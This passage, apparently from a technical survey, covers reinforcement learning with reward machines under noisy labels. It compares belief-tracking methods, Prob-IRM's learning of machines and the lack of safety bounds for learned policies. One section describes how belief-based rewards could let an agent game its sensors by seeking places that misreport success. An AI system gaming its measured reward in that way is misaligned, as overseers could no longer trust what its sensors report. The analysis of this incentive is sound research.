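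The 2022 paper has a stronger theorem. If the belief network and the policy both reach their global optimum, the networks are large enough, and the policy gives every possible run a non-zero probability, then the belief is correct and the policy is optimal. However, nobody can normally check that a trained network has reached a global optimum.

### What the agents learned to do

The 2024 experiments use four simulated tasks. Besides mining, there are two grid worlds with image observations:

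- In Traffic Light, a car must cross an intersection to collect a package and then return home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light if it reverses through the intersection. The penalty for crossing on red arrives only when the car gets home.
- In Kitchen, a robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot cannot see this until it enters the kitchen.

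In the fourth task, Colour Matching, an instruction names one of 18 colours and a robot car must touch the pillar of that colour. The table shows typical behaviour in the first three tasks.

| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
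| Kitchen | does the remaining chores | stays outside the kitchen | does the remaining chores |

In Traffic Light, the light is red about 36% of the time. Because this is below one half, Naive labels a blind crossing as legal. If the agent made two blind crossings at unrelated times, the probability that at least one was on red would be 0.59, but Naive would still record no violation.

In Kitchen, IBU treats each step outside as a new 1/3 chance that a chore is done. After ten steps it assigns a probability of about 0.95 to all three chores having been done, while the correct probability is 1/27, or about 0.04. Naive succeeds here because it assumes with certainty that no chore is done. This is often false, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what remains.

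These agents trained on true rewards, so a false belief never brought them any reward. The mistakes probably come from the learned estimates of future reward. In Gold Mining, the agents used Q-learning, which estimates an action's value partly from the estimated value of the situation that follows. That estimate was a linear function of the belief. If having gold has led to reward in other runs, an extra dig that only raises the robot's belief that it has gold also raises its estimate of future reward.

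The 2022 paper tested the cause more directly by varying the size of the errors in the robot's estimates. Thresholding worked well until an error was large enough to misclassify a cell, and then failed. IBU did poorly overall. A version of IBU that accounted for all digs in one cell having the same result was much more robust, so the independence assumption caused much of the failure. In the 2024 Gold Mining test, "TDM" is this hand-written version of IBU, not a trained network.

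In the other three tasks, the abstraction models were neural networks, first trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, training continued on data from the agent's own runs. In every task, TDM performed nearly as well as an agent that saw the true labels, averaged over eight training runs. A recurrent policy that ignored the reward machine made little progress in any of them. TDM also predicted the machine's state most accurately on 100 test episodes of random behaviour per task.

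In Colour Matching, all three methods learned a good policy, although only TDM predicted the machine's state well on random behaviour. The other two methods gave uncertain predictions mainly when the car was at the edge of a pillar's range, and a trained car can avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. An agent that chooses its own actions can therefore sometimes compensate for poor inference.

TDM's main drawback is the training data it needs. Its network predicts the states of one particular machine, so each new task requires a new network and new runs with known machine states. If an important transition is rare in those runs, the network may never learn to recognise it. Naive and IBU can reuse a general-purpose model. In Traffic Light, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o about images of the scene. Both methods performed nearly as well with GPT-4o, which had no task-specific training, as with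 a purpose-built classifier.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

So far the designer has supplied the reward machine. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns the machine too. The method, Prob-IRM, assumes that the agent sees the state of the world and has one unreliable sensor per proposition. It also assumes that a reliable source, such as a human supervisor, tells the agent when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded.

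The method works in a loop:

1. The agent converts each sensor reading into a probability with Bayes' rule. In one example, 2 of 108 cells have a coffee machine and the sensor is right 99% of the time in both directions. A detection then means coffee with a probability of only 0.65, because coffee is rare.
2. From each recorded run, the method draws ten possible versions, including each proposition at each step with its estimated probability.
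3. A logic-learning program, ILASP, searches for a small machine that accepts the successful runs, rejects the failed ones and does neither for unfinished ones. It pays a penalty for every example that the machine gets wrong, so it can ignore a few unlikely versions instead of building a complicated machine to fit them.
4. The agent trains a policy with the new machine, using IBU to track the machine's state. If the belief at the end of episodes disagrees too much with the true outcomes, ILASP runs again.

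Parac and colleagues tested this at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Confidence is the probability that a detection is correct, not the share of all readings that are correct. If 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that errs about once in 213 readings. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required event were noisy.

The first three tasks in the table take place in a grid of offices, where the agent must deliver coffee, deliver coffee and mail, or visit four places in order. In the other tasks, it must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Prob-IRM extends ISA, an earlier method that assumes correct labels.

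| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solved at every level | good only without noise | not solved |
| Coffee and mail | solved at every level | good only without noise | not solved |
| Four places | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | good only without noise | not solved |
| Three balls (two tasks) | solved at every level | good only without noise | learns more slowly |
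| Four balls | solved at every level | not solved | not solved |

Prob-IRM usually performed almost as well as an agent given a correct handmade reward machine, though it often took longer to train. It has trouble with long tasks because error-free examples of success become rare. At a confidence of 0.8, performance began to fall when the agent had to visit four places in order and dropped sharply at five.

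How well a simple threshold worked depended on the value chosen. When the simulated sensors had a confidence of 0.8, treating every proposition above 0.7 as true worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent could not learn a reward machine. A harder test replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, which produced both missed detections and false alarms for every proposition. In this test, neither Prob-IRM nor the agent with the handmade reward machine learned to do the task reliably.

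The learned reward machine may also differ from the task the designer had in mind. Suppose the task requires both getting coffee and reaching the office, but the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Every run that reaches the office then includes coffee, so ILASP selects the smaller reward machine that requires only the office. That reward machine fits all the runs, but it would be wrong in a building where the agent could reach the office without passing the coffee machine.

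### Rewards for the fact and rewards for the reading

Prob-IRM uses IBU, and Parac and colleagues acknowledge that it inflates beliefs. In their example, an agent stays in one cell while the coffee sensor reports coffee three times, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. They describe this as an increase without new information, which is right if the sensor repeats the same error in the same place. If its errors are independent, the readings are informative, but IBU still combines them wrongly:

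| Readings in one cell | Correct if errors repeat | Correct if errors are independent | IBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| coffee three times | 0.65 | above 0.999 | 0.96 |
| coffee, then no coffee | cannot occur | 0.02 | 0.65 |

This matters more here than in the work of Li and colleagues, because the policy's reward comes from the belief. At each step, the reward is the increase in the agent's belief that it has succeeded, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure, apart from the small initial beliefs. A further bonus for progress through the machine speeds up learning. Training therefore favors policies that end an episode with a high belief in success, and a false detection at the last step earns nearly as much reward as a correct one.

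An agent could in principle learn to make the sensor report a proposition that is false, for example by going to a place that the sensor always misreads. Parac and colleagues do not describe an agent that did this, and they report that belief inflation had little practical effect in their experiments. Their simulated sensors make rare, random errors, so fetching the coffee is usually quicker than waiting for a false alarm. Classifiers that misread particular places would be a better test, but Parac and colleagues do not report whether the agents in their classifier experiment sought out such places.

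A milder problem is that episodes can end too early. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the belief that it is over reaches one half. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, small probabilities of success built up over many steps and could end the episode before the agent had delivered anything. This affected the agent with the handmade machine more than Prob-IRM, whose learned machine let the belief in success build up more slowly.

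The reliable end-of-episode signal doesn't remove the incentive. It ends episodes and determines when Prob-IRM learns a new machine, but the policy's reward still depends on its belief. Li and colleagues avoid the incentive by using true rewards in training, which requires a person or system that can determine which propositions are true during every training run.

### Why a learned policy comes without a bound

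These methods maximise expected reward, and none gives a lower bound on the probability that the trained agent satisfies its specification. When moves are penalised, as in the 2024 mining task, maximising expected reward can favour a short route over a more reliable one, as in the planner of Taheri and Aksaray. A good average score over eight training runs is also a poor guide to how often one policy will fail.

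*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) describes an agent that tries to learn, for each pair of a belief and an automaton state, the highest expected reward and the highest probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula about its beliefs. Except when exploring, the agent takes only actions for which the learned probability is 1.

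The paper proves that the values converge as the number of samples grows without limit. It gives no error bound for a finite number of samples and reports no experiments. The method is also meant to work when the transition and observation probabilities are unknown, but its belief update uses both.

Two further steps look wrong. The learning rule sets the satisfaction probability to 1 at every accepting automaton state, although the formula requires the run to visit such states infinitely often. For "eventually always keep the belief in danger below 0.1", the automaton may move to an accepting state at any time on a guess that the condition will hold from then on, so the value would be 1 from the start. The proof also assumes that the satisfaction probability is a convex function of the belief, which is false for belief thresholds, as we saw in the example of the drone that had to locate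 its target. Even a correct version would bound only the probability of satisfying a formula about beliefs.

Stronger guarantees exist when the model is known. *REBA* (2026) describes recent results for POMDPs in which certain events reveal the hidden state. For these POMDPs, an algorithm can decide questions about LTL formulas that are undecidable in general. *REBA* also notes that existing guarantees depend on known discrete models or restricted classes of problems, which an agent learning by trial and error usually does not have.

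A developer can still test a policy after training by freezing it and using the true labels to count violations. If 500 independent test runs contain none, the violation risk is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, whatever method produced the policy. This bound requires true labels for the test runs and applies only while conditions stay the same.
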